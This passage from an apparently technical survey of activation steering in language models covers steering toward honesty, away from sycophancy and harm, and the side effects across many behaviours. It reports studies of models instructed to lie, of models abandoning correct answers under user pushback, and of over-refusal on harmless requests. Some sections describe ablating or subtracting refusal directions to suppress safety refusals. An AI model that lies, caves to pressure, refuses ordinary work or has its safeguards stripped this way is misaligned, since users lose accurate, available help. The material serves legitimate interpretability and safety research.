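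Steering with such a direction can raise accuracy on some items and lower it on others. Suppose a model correctly judges 70% of true statements and 70% of false ones. Adding a vector that makes it answer "true" more often might raise its accuracy to 90% on the true statements and lower it to 50% on the false ones.

| Statements in the test | Accuracy before steering | Accuracy after steering |
|---|---|---|
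| All true | 70% | 90% |
| All false | 70% | 50% |
| Half true, half false | 70% | 70% |
| 80% true, 20% false | 70% | 82% |
| 20% true, 80% false | 70% | 58% |

The vector would seem to have no effect on a balanced test. On an unbalanced test, it would seem to make the model better or worse at recognizing truth, even though it had only made the model more inclined to answer "true".

By the last-layer rule, a fixed vector added in the last layer changes the gap between the logits of "true" and "false" by the same amount for every statement. A change that corrects a wrong "false" can therefore also turn a correct "false" into a wrong "true". To raise accuracy on both true and false statements, the vector's effect must depend on the statement. A vector added in an earlier layer could have such an effect, because later layers respond to it differently in different contexts. The neurons described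 earlier that raise the logit of "true" and lower that of "false" also affect the verdict whether or not it is correct.

Jayabahu observed the opposing changes in a harder version of the game, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. As the strength of steering along the ally-trained direction went from negative to positive in Qwen2.5-14B, truthful answers to rivals rose from 52.6% to 68.9% when the true bit was 1 and fell from 18.6% to 11.4% when it was 0. There were 84 more truthful answers in the first group and 35 fewer in the second, so the overall rate across the roughly 1,000 conversations would rise by about five percentage points.

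A stronger push had a more extreme effect on Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to deceive rivals in the original game. Without steering, it told rivals the truth about 21% of the time. With a large enough push at layer 24, it always answered 1, whatever the bit was. About half the bits were 1, so truthful answers rose to about 50%, which could be mistaken for a large gain in honesty. Reversing the vector made the model always answer 0, which was also truthful about 50% of the time.

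These results don't establish that the direction represents only the expected answer. Jayabahu points out that the same pattern could appear if the direction represented the bit itself and the model used it, because adding a fixed amount of "the bit is 1" to every conversation would also help in one group and hurt in the other. A different experiment would push toward the correct bit in each conversation, which would require the experimenter to know the answer in advance.

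The direction trained on both allies and rivals was better for reading the truth but worse for changing the answer. At layer 32 of the instructed Gemma model, when the bit was 1, it moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, while the ally-trained direction moved it between 16% and 93%. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar mismatch in LLaMA-2-13B. Logistic regression and the difference of means classified the Spanish vocabulary statements about equally well, but the difference of means had roughly twice the effect on the model's verdicts.

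## Steering toward honesty

A statement is true if it matches the world, and sincere if it matches what the network encodes. A correct answer must be true and also resolve the question, which an admission of ignorance leaves open. The table applies these distinctions to the earlier example of a model naming the capital of Australia.

| Reply | What the network encodes | True | Sincere | Correct answer |
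|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Canberra | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Sydney" | Sydney | No | Yes | No |
| "Sydney" | Canberra | No | No | No |
| "Canberra" | Sydney | Yes | No | Yes |
| "A city in Australia" | Canberra | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I don't know" | No answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I don't know" | Canberra | No | No | No |

Many experiments count only correct answers. If steering makes these more common, they could have replaced lies, errors or admissions of ignorance. Similarly, if steering makes lies less common, correct answers, errors or admissions of ignorance could have replaced them.

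How a vector is made also affects which column it tracks. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early attempt to make language models more truthful, uses questions with labelled answers to find attention heads and directions related to telling the truth, then shifts activations along those directions while the model answers. Truth labels put sincere errors and lies in the same class. Like the two-way probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested, they also have no class for ignorance. A vector made by the usual method of contrasting honest and lying prompts tracks sincerity more closely, but it may partly represent the instruction.

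### What replaces a lie

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on 200 pairs of honest and lying prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asked the model to describe the capital of France factually, and the second asked it to state that the capital is Berlin. They used the main axis of variation among the activation differences as their steering vector and added it in layers 10 to 15. When the prompt told the model to lie, steering toward honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0%.

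The other 40% of replies were not necessarily lies. Huan and colleagues note that a model under this kind of control may also refuse or produce gibberish.

To see where the vector moved the activations, the researchers compared correct answers to honest prompts, wrong answers to honest prompts (hallucinations) and replies to prompts instructing the model to lie (lies). The activations formed three partly overlapping clusters along the two main axes of variation. Hallucinations were closer to correct answers than lies were, as expected if the network represented sincerity. However, the instruction to lie could also explain why lies were farther away, since the honest prompts did not contain it.

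Steering moved the lies partway toward the truths, and later layers moved them further without more steering. But the vector did not point straight at the truth cluster. Suppose the lies are 10 units from the truths and the vector points 30° away from the line between them. A steered activation is closest to the truths, 5 units away, after moving 8.7 units. After 17.3 units, it is 10 units away again. Huan and colleagues warn that steering too strongly can also promote unintended features and make the output less coherent or relevant.

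Their ablation experiment gives better evidence that the truth can replace a lie. They first applied the model's output vectors to its intermediate activations just before it lied about Australia's capital. At the question mark, the late layers favoured "Canberra", but over the next few tokens they favoured other cities, and the model answered "Melbourne". The correct answer was evidently available before the lie.

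The researchers then searched for attention heads whose removal most reduced lying. They used questions that the model answered correctly more than 90% of the time when honest and less than 10% of the time when told to lie. After they removed 12 of the 1,024 heads, the model was about as likely to give a wrong answer when told to lie as it was without that instruction. They calculated the probability of a wrong answer as 1 minus the probability of the correct one, so refusals and gibberish would have counted as lies, and the correct answer must have become very likely. Because the model could answer these questions, the test doesn't show what replaces a lie when the model can't produce the correct answer.

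Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.3% to 59.7% at the steering strength that had tripled the share of honest answers.

Steering away from one kind of lie can also produce another. Huan and colleagues made a contrast vector between malicious lies and white lies, and another between stating falsehoods and leaving out important facts. In one example, they told the model to lie maliciously about a burnt, bad-tasting cake. Subtracting the malicious direction made it call the cake "divine", which is still a lie. Steering toward omission produced "It's quite an interesting flavor profile, isn't it?" This reply contains no clear falsehood, so a count of false statements would show an improvement, but the listener still wouldn't learn that the cake tastes bad.

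### Accuracy and giving in to the user

A model may answer correctly and then abandon the answer when the user objects. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied this form of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They asked two small models questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and then replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?"

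The researchers trained probes on attention heads to distinguish replies in which the model gave in from those in which it did not, and subtracted the resulting directions as the model answered. The table compares this with asking the model to be truthful in the system prompt and with adding random directions to the heads. The last column gives the share of correct first answers that the model abandoned.

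| Model and method | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, unchanged | 52.4% | 42.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, truthful prompt | 62.8% | 48.1% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, random direction | 50.0% | 42.7% | 45.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy direction | 54.8% | 53.6% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unchanged | 51.8% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, truthful prompt | 58.5% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
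| Llama-3.2-3B, random direction | 54.2% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sycophancy direction | 51.2% | 49.3% | 25.0% |

The truthful prompt made Gemma's first answers more accurate but did not change the fraction of correct answers it later abandoned. Because more of its first answers were correct, it abandoned about 26 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 21.

Steering Gemma along the truthful direction from *Inference-Time Intervention* had a similar effect. Both answers became more accurate, but the abandonment rate hardly changed. Genadi and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms govern accuracy and resistance to pressure. The average cosine similarity between the truthful and sycophancy directions was −0.22, so subtracting the sycophancy direction pushes only slightly toward truthfulness. They made this comparison only in Gemma.

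A vector could also reduce sycophancy by making the model less likely to change any answer, in which case it would correct fewer of its own mistakes. The table lets us check this, because every correct second answer is either a correct first answer that the model kept or a wrong one that it corrected. In Gemma, subtracting the sycophancy direction raised the number of correct answers kept from 31 to 36 per 100 questions and the number of mistakes corrected from about 12 to 18, so more than half of the improvement came from corrections. In Llama, the number of correct answers kept rose from 25 to 38 while corrections fell from 12 to 11, so the improvement came from keeping correct answers.

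Random directions also reduced abandonment in Llama, by about a third as much as the sycophancy direction, so part of the sycophancy direction's effect may come from disturbing the heads in any direction. The judge classified answers only as correct or incorrect, so the results don't show whether steering changed the number of hedges. They also don't show whether abandoning an answer was insincere, since the objection may have changed what the network encoded as the answer.

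### Admitting ignorance

A model may decline to answer because the question is ambiguous, because it lacks the knowledge or because the request is harmful. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) computes a difference-of-means vector for each reason, using 64 pairs of closely matched prompts. For missing knowledge, one prompt might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other who wrote an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*.

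In Qwen3-4B, the most effective vectors for ambiguity and missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.16. The similarity was 0.19 for missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. These values are low, but several times the typical size for random directions. All three vectors point from answering toward not answering, which may explain this overlap.

The cross-effects were less symmetrical than the angles between the vectors. Steering with the ambiguity vector changed how often the model declined questions about invented things, but not how often it refused harmful requests. Steering with either of the other two vectors affected all three kinds of abstention. Adding the vectors also made the model decline more questions it should have answered.

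Subtracting the harm vector could produce fabrications. Itai and colleagues asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model was uncertain without steering, but named an actress who does not exist when the harm vector was subtracted. The study's judge recorded only whether the model declined to answer, not whether its answers were correct. But a question about something invented has no correct answer, so answering it usually means making something up.

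Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Most refusals were admissions of ignorance that began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei found a direction that separated refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B and added or subtracted it once, just before the first word of the reply. The table shows results for 30 questions of each type, with the size of the change given as a fraction of the activation's typical length.

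| Original reply | Push | Correct | Wrong | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 toward refusal | 0–10% | 60–70% | 30% |
| Refusal | 0.3 away from refusal | 7% | 53% | 40% |
| Correct | 0.9 toward refusal | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Correct | 0.3 away from refusal | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the push removed a refusal, a wrong answer usually replaced it. Random pushes of the same size removed almost no refusals, so general disruption doesn't explain the change. The push toward refusal also eliminated 43% of the correct answers, and more of these became wrong answers than refusals.

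This direction mainly controlled how the reply began. Of the originally wrong replies, 97% now opened like a refusal, but most then gave an answer. Forcing the reply to begin with "As", without changing any activations, produced refusals 37% of the time. The judge also accepted some false statements as refusals, such as a reply that there was no United States Attorney General in February 2025.

### Steering toward the correct answer

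Kazei also tested a direction that separated correct answers from wrong ones in Qwen3-1.7B. The strongest push in either direction made 17% of the wrong answers correct and 17–20% of the correct answers incorrect. If the direction controlled correctness, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. Only 10 of the 30 wrong answers ever became correct, and five of those accounted for most of the changes. On these questions the model was already close to giving the right answer, so almost any disturbance could change the result.

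This result is in tension with the improvements others have reported for inference-time intervention. Kazei points to differences between the experiments. Inference-time intervention changes selected attention heads, contrasts truthful answers with untruthful ones, and has mostly been associated with TruthfulQA. Kazei changed the whole activation at one layer, contrasted correct recall with wrong recall, and used questions about particular facts, many obscure or recent.

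How well steering toward honesty works may depend most on which questions the model is asked. A model may encode both a popular misconception and the truth, and a steering vector can then favour one over the other. But if the model never learned who won an award, a general direction for correctness cannot supply the name.

The choice of model may also have contributed, because Kazei tested the correctness vector only in Qwen, where there was little evidence of a correctness signal to steer. Qwen's correctness probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prediction from the question and its difficulty category, which is within the noise. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's advantage was 25 points on one set of trivia questions and 21 on another.

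Even a clear signal may not help the model solve a problem. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to play an arithmetic game. The player combines some of six numbers to reach a target, and the model writes out its search, including any backtracking. For example, the numbers might be 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target 425. Starting with 10 × 50 = 500 works, because 500 − 75 = 425. Starting with 6 × 75 = 450 can lead to a dead end.

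By the end of the search, probes could predict with an AUC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct. The researchers then steered with vectors from these probes, with differences of means, and with vectors optimized to make correct answers more likely. In the best results on 256 test problems, steering corrected five answers and made three or four correct ones wrong. A probe vector applied to all 22 attention heads corrected three answers and made seven correct ones wrong. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

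Steering with the vectors did change the length of the solutions and the amount of backtracking. But a push toward "correct" doesn't specify which two numbers to combine next. A wrong step in this game has many possible replacements, and most of them may also be wrong. Nwadike and colleagues studied one tiny model, so larger models could behave differently.

In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved mathematical reasoning in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that activations from correct and incorrect reasoning overlap, so a method that steers incorrect reasoning will also steer some correct reasoning, which can turn a correct solution into a wrong one. With a difference-of-means direction, the push on correct reasoning was 0.394 times as strong as the push on incorrect reasoning. If 80% of a model's solutions are correct, the total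 push on correct solutions is 0.8 × 0.394 = 0.32, compared with 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 on incorrect ones.

Their method, DynaSteer, uses a direction that takes account of the spread within each group as well as the difference between their averages. It also adjusts the strength of the push:

strength = α tanh(max(0, (μ − s)/σ)).

Here s is the activation's score along the direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct reasoning. An activation at or above the mean receives no push, while one that is a standard deviation below it receives a push of 0.76α. DynaSteer steers only when the model is uncertain about a sentence. It then discards that sentence and generates it again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

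| Model | No steering | Inference-time intervention | DynaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.2 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.8 | 48.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.2 | 86.2 |

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary difference-of-means steering does more harm than good. However, when they used a difference-of-means direction in DynaSteer, Qwen3-1.7B scored 72.6%, higher than its score without steering. The overlap seems to have reduced the benefit without reversing it, at least when the method also limits where and how strongly it steers.

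Some of the gain may come from giving the model a second attempt at a sentence. When the researchers restarted failed solutions several times from their most uncertain points, without steering, at least one attempt reached the correct answer in 58% of cases. As in the successful experiments on lying and sycophancy, the model was often already able to produce the correct answer.

### When the model doesn't have the answer

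Honesty steering is best supported in cases where the network encodes the right answer but something keeps it out of the reply. Removing a few attention heads restored correct answers in a model told to lie, and subtracting the sycophancy direction helped Llama keep correct answers under pressure. Correct answers became more common in both experiments, so the improvement was not just a shift from lies to refusals.

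When a model doesn't know the answer, steering it away from lying can only produce an error, a hedge or an admission of ignorance. Which one it produces probably depends on how it already tends to respond. Kazei found that when models were asked about events after their training data ended, Llama 3.2 3B declined to answer in 97.5% of the cases where it didn't answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in only 37%.

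If both models knew the answers to 70 of 100 such questions, and steering stopped them from lying without changing anything else, both would give 70 correct answers. On the other 30, Llama would admit ignorance about 29 times and make one error, while Qwen would admit ignorance about 11 times and make 19 errors. If the questions were about older, obscure facts, Qwen might get all 30 wrong, since it never declined to answer that kind of question in Kazei's tests.

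## Steering away from harmful behaviour

Steering a model away from writing a message that would humiliate a user's classmate leaves open what it will do instead. When the user asks for the message, the model could refuse, suggest a message that might settle the quarrel, or evade the request by talking about bullying in general. It could also do a different kind of harm, such as telling the user that the classmate deserves to suffer.

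Safety tests rarely distinguish a useful, safe answer from an evasion. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) used several sets of harmful requests, including HarmBench and XSTest. For HarmBench, it reports only how often the model did what the request asked. For XSTest, it labels replies as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Neither measure shows whether a safe reply was also useful.

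### Subtracting a harm or adding an alternative

An experimenter can subtract a vector for the harmful behaviour or add a vector for a desired one. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.5, refuses with probability 0.3, gives a safe answer with probability 0.15 and evades with probability 0.05. If we treat the four replies as competing outputs, we can use the last-layer rule to calculate how these probabilities change when one logit changes by 3 and the others stay fixed.

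| Change | Comply | Refuse | Safe answer | Evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Comply −3 | 0.047 | 0.572 | 0.286 | 0.095 |
| Refuse +3 | 0.074 | 0.896 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Safe answer +3 | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.780 | 0.013 |

Subtracting the compliance vector keeps the other three replies in their original proportions, as subtracting the bird vector did for mammals and fish. Adding the refusal vector makes safe answers much rarer, because refusal competes with them as well as with compliance. Adding the safe-answer vector produces a useful and harmless reply 78% of the time, but it leaves the most compliance of the three interventions, so a test that counts only compliance would rank it last.

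In practice, steering vectors rarely change the probability of only one option. For example, a single-concept vector for harmful answers may include a component shared with safe answers, such as giving detailed instructions, so subtracting the vector could also make safe answers less likely.

Adding a desired trait can also reduce a model's general ability. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, with one method, steering Llama-3.3-70B toward compassion largely preserved general ability, but steering it toward honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. The method treated "honest" and "dishonest" as an exhaustive pair, and neutral text fell on the dishonest side of its boundary, so it strongly steered text that had nothing to do with lying.

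### Side effects on other kinds of harm

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used 18 datasets to measure how steering one safety-related behaviour changes others. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce hallucination, social bias and refusal. Reducing refusal works against safety, and they included it to test how robust the models' safeguards are.

The benchmark compares five methods. Two ablate a difference-of-means direction. One of these sets the activation's component along that direction to zero, and the other sets the component to its average for the contrasting examples. The remaining three methods add a vector. One gets the vector from a difference of means, and the other two get it from a main axis of variation.

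In these tests, "not hallucinating" covers several behaviours. The model should decline to answer a question if the passage lacks the answer, point out the contradiction if the passage contradicts itself, and follow the passage if the passage contradicts common knowledge. Separate questions test whether the model makes things up when it answers from memory.

Siu and colleagues measure success on the target as the share of the remaining gap that steering closes,

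effectiveness = (y′ − y) / (1 − y),

where y is the score before steering and y′ the score after it. Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 gives 0.5. They measure side effects, which they call entanglement, as the square root of the average squared change in the other scores. If one score falls by 6 points and another rises by 2, the entanglement is √((36 + 4)/2) ≈ 4.5 points, and the harmful change accounts for 36/40, or 90%, of the squared total. The table gives the entanglement in points, with the harmful share in brackets.

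| Behaviour affected | Steering toward less refusal | Steering toward less hallucination | Steering toward less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | target | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | target |
| Social behaviour | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Truthfulness | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
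| Moral judgment | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger, since they account for 84% of the sum of squared changes. Reasoning hardly changed under any of the three kinds of steering, so testing only reasoning would have revealed little about the other changes.

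"Social behaviour" covers sycophancy, favouring a particular company's products, claiming human qualities and trying to prolong a conversation. Suppressing refusal through steering made sycophancy and attempts to prolong the conversation significantly more common. This may be because the refusal direction partly represents not going along with the user, but the experiments don't test this.

Bias was hard to reduce, with effectiveness below 20% even in the successful cases, perhaps because the models already scored well. Steering against bias still changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model.

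The side effects also depended on how the researchers made the vector. Two methods raised Llama's accuracy by about half on questions it had to answer from memory. One also reduced hallucination about the contents of a passage, while the other increased it.

Siu and colleagues also steered models toward a desired trait, choosing the morally correct option in short dilemmas. This raised Llama's morality score by up to 21.2% but had almost no effect on Qwen's. With two of the methods, Llama also hallucinated less about passages, but it hallucinated more when answering from memory and became more biased.

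The open-ended replies in these tests were at most 64 tokens long, so the researchers would have missed a reply that began safely and became harmful later.

### Persona vectors during use and during training

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. They can then subtract the vector while the model is in use. In preventative steering, they instead add it during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and remove it afterwards.

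Adding a harmful trait's vector to the activations during training can, counterintuitively, reduce how much of the trait the model learns. Suppose fitting the training data requires the activation to move 3 units along the trait's direction. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to produce all 3. If the vector already supplies 2, the weights need to produce only 1, and only that 1 remains after the vector is removed. If the data require no movement, the weights must learn to produce −2 to cancel the vector, so the finished model ends up further from the trait than it began.

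In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. The fine-tuning also made the model hallucinate more. For each approach, they then chose the steering strength that brought hallucination back to its original level.

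| Condition | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| After fine-tuning, no steering | 93% |
| Hallucination vector subtracted during use | 37% |
| Hallucination vector added during fine-tuning | 79% |

Chen and Arditi point out that new facts and fabrications both fall outside what the model originally learned. The two therefore probably share a component, roughly "say something unfamiliar". Subtracting the hallucination vector while the model is in use would remove part of that component and suppress new facts along with fabrications. Preventative steering lost far fewer of the new facts.

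Subtraction during use also substantially lowered the MMLU score, while preventative steering preserved it. However, steering during use doesn't always lower scores this much. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports losses of at most 2.25 points in 11 models at moderate strengths, and less than one point in nine of them. Chen and Arditi steered every layer, and strongly enough to undo an effect of fine-tuning, which may explain the larger drop.

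On medical data that did not encourage any of the traits, preventative steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero, as expected from the cancellation argument. Scores for "evil" were already close to zero and stayed there.

To check the effect on refusal, which MMLU doesn't measure, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy, with and without preventative steering. The table shows how much of the trait remained at the highest steering strength, and how often the model carried out harmful requests from HarmBench.

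| Trait and model | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests carried out, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |

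MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points within any of these series. The hallucination vector reduced compliance with harmful requests far more than it reduced hallucination. Part of this effect probably came from restoring refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have eroded. Steering a model away from making things up may also make it more likely to decline in general, as suggested by the overlap between abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing harmful requests.

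The traits themselves were harder to reduce than in Chen and Arditi's experiments. Tang's group steered only one layer, so the network could still have learned the trait in the others. Stronger steering also didn't always increase refusal. In Llama, the share of harmful requests carried out fell to 14.5% at an intermediate strength, then rose to 22.0% at a higher one.

Results also differed between tests. When Tang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B against sycophancy, the model's HarmBench result ended where it started, but its compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Steering for a harmless aim can therefore weaken refusal, and the angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction does not reliably predict when this will happen.

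### Adding refusal and ablating it

Ablating a direction changes an activation only if the activation has a component along that direction, whereas adding it changes every activation. Addition shows whether a direction is enough to produce refusal, and ablation shows whether refusal depends on it.

Adding a direction can cause a behaviour even when removing that direction doesn't prevent it. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two signals reaches 3, where one signal represents harmful content and the other an instruction to refuse. Adding 3 units of the harm signal makes the model refuse a harmless request. But if the prompt contains an instruction to refuse, the model still refuses after the harm signal is removed, because the instruction signal is enough to trigger refusal.

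*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tests both interventions with one, two, three and five directions. Ablating several directions removes the activation's component in the space they span. The paper defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both produce and suppress the behaviour. Extra directions should improve control up to that number and add little beyond it.

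The researchers distinguished safety refusal, which harmful requests trigger, from general refusal, such as declining to explain nuclear fusion because the system prompt forbids all help. For safety refusal, they compared activations on harmful and harmless requests. For general refusal, they compared refusals with helpful answers to the same harmless questions. A second model judged whether each steered reply was coherent and whether it was a refusal.

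One direction was enough to control safety refusal in both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding it produced refusals, and ablating it suppressed them. Using more directions helped little. Several different directions worked about equally well, so there is no single "refusal vector".

General refusal behaved differently. In Llama, adding up to three directions improved control, but ablating even five barely suppressed refusal. In Qwen, ablation changed the model's behaviour but also made many replies incoherent. Ablating the safety directions did little to suppress general refusal in either model, which fits the example with two separate signals.

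The method may partly explain the asymmetry. Wang and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for addition on separate data, but used a default setting for ablation. They also took the general-refusal activations from the end of a finished reply. The resulting directions may represent having just refused more than deciding to refuse, in which case removing them would come too late to affect the decision.

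This study counts an ablation as successful if the model gives any coherent reply that isn't clearly a refusal, whether it complies, evades the request or gives a safe answer. So even where adding and ablating a direction have opposite effects on refusal, they don't necessarily have opposite effects on compliance.

### Over-refusal

When steering suppresses compliance, refusal is the alternative most likely to increase, and it can increase on harmless requests too. Wang and colleagues tested adding the refusal direction only on harmless questions, so every success was an over-refusal. Siu and colleagues did not test steering toward more refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. Their models also complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests before steering, which left little room for improvement.

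Adding a fixed vector can do more harm than good even if the model still answers most harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and steering adds 3 to the log-odds of refusal in both cases. Refusal of harmful requests rises to 99.4%, and refusal of harmless ones to 29%. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the model refuses about 9 more harmful requests and about 2,700 more harmless ones.

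Avoiding this requires steering that depends on the request. Siu and colleagues tested a version that steers only when the prompt's activation is similar enough to a chosen direction. It generally reduced side effects while changing refusal or hallucination by the same amount, but it worked poorly for bias, because prompts about bias were too hard to distinguish from ordinary instructions.

Over-refusal is also easy to overlook. XSTest is designed to detect exaggerated caution, but Tang and colleagues report results only for its unsafe prompts. The large drops in compliance in their hallucination experiments could therefore have come with more refusals of harmless requests. A stable MMLU score shows that the model still answers exam questions, but it might still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

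## Forecasting and limiting side effects

An experimenter who checks only the target behaviour will miss most side effects, but measuring every other behaviour after every intervention takes a lot of work. Ong and colleagues measured a large set of behaviours once, then tested whether they could have predicted the results without steering.

### The effects of steering on 67 behaviours

The 67 behaviours include asking clarifying questions, showing empathy, explaining code and detecting harmful intent. The researchers made a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, using about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour. Some vectors failed to change their intended behaviour, which left 52 working vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

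They steered with each vector on 96 prompts, ranging from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones. They used five evenly spaced strengths, from negative to positive, and generated four replies to each prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 replies per model. A larger language model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

For each prompt, Ong's group fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j as the strength of vector i increased. They then calculated

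effect of i on j = average slope over the prompts × range of strengths.

Each vector's range was as wide as possible without making the text degenerate. The cross-effect matrix lists the effect of steering each behaviour (rows) on each measured behaviour (columns).

Depending on the model, 33–50% of the effects on other behaviours were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A typical steering vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points. In a smaller test, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

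One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. It ran from terse replies to elaborate ones with more examples, background and unrequested suggestions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward minimal answers lowered the score for initiative by 0.90 points. The 64% doesn't simply reflect overlap between the scoring instructions, because the main pattern in replies without steering explained only 9–10% of the variation in scores. But many side effects were separate from this pattern, and at least 80% of the significant side effects kept their sign after the researchers removed it.

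Most of these behaviours aren't strict alternatives, since a reply can, for instance, be thorough and also disclose uncertainty. Some pairs came close, because an ordinary reply that scored high on one behaviour scored low on the other at least 95% of the time. These pairs made up 12–17% of the significant effects and almost exactly the same share of all pairs, so they were no more likely than other pairs to affect each other. However, two behaviours may rarely appear together just because they suit different prompts, as empathy and code explanation do. The result is therefore weak evidence about sets like languages, where the options are alternative ways to fill the same words.

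The straight-line fit can also miss some side effects. In the earlier experiment on emotions, arousal rose whether the valence vector was added or subtracted. A single slope would reflect only the difference between the two increases. It could also miss a sibling that rises under weak steering and falls under strong steering. Ong's group found some curvature, but it was usually small.

### Why similar vectors can have different effects

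Researchers often use cosine similarity to check whether steering one behaviour is likely to affect another. On behaviours left out of the fit, it explained only 1%, 6% and 19% of the variation in the cross-effect matrix for the three models. The best of five variants explained 23% in one model, but the best variant differed between models and could be identified only after measuring the effects.

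Similarity to the refusal direction was no better as a safety check, since vectors more similar to that direction did not increase refusal more.

Part of the problem is that two behaviours can have effects of opposite sign on each other. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps thorough answers tend to mention what is unknown, while answers that dwell on it explain less. The effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other.

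Any symmetric measure, such as cosine similarity, must predict the same sign for both effects in a pair, so it will get one wrong when the signs are opposite. If 26% of pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could still get 87% of the signs right, so asymmetry alone can't explain why cosine similarity did so badly.

A more general explanation is that the vector that produces a behaviour can differ from the one later layers use to read it, as in the earlier example with "cat" and "happy". Suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and later layers read the two behaviours with (1, −0.5) and (0.4, 1).

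| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness (1, 0) | +1 | +0.4 |
| Uncertainty disclosure (0, 1) | −0.5 | +1 |

The two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, yet each affects the behaviour the other is meant to steer, and these two effects have opposite signs.

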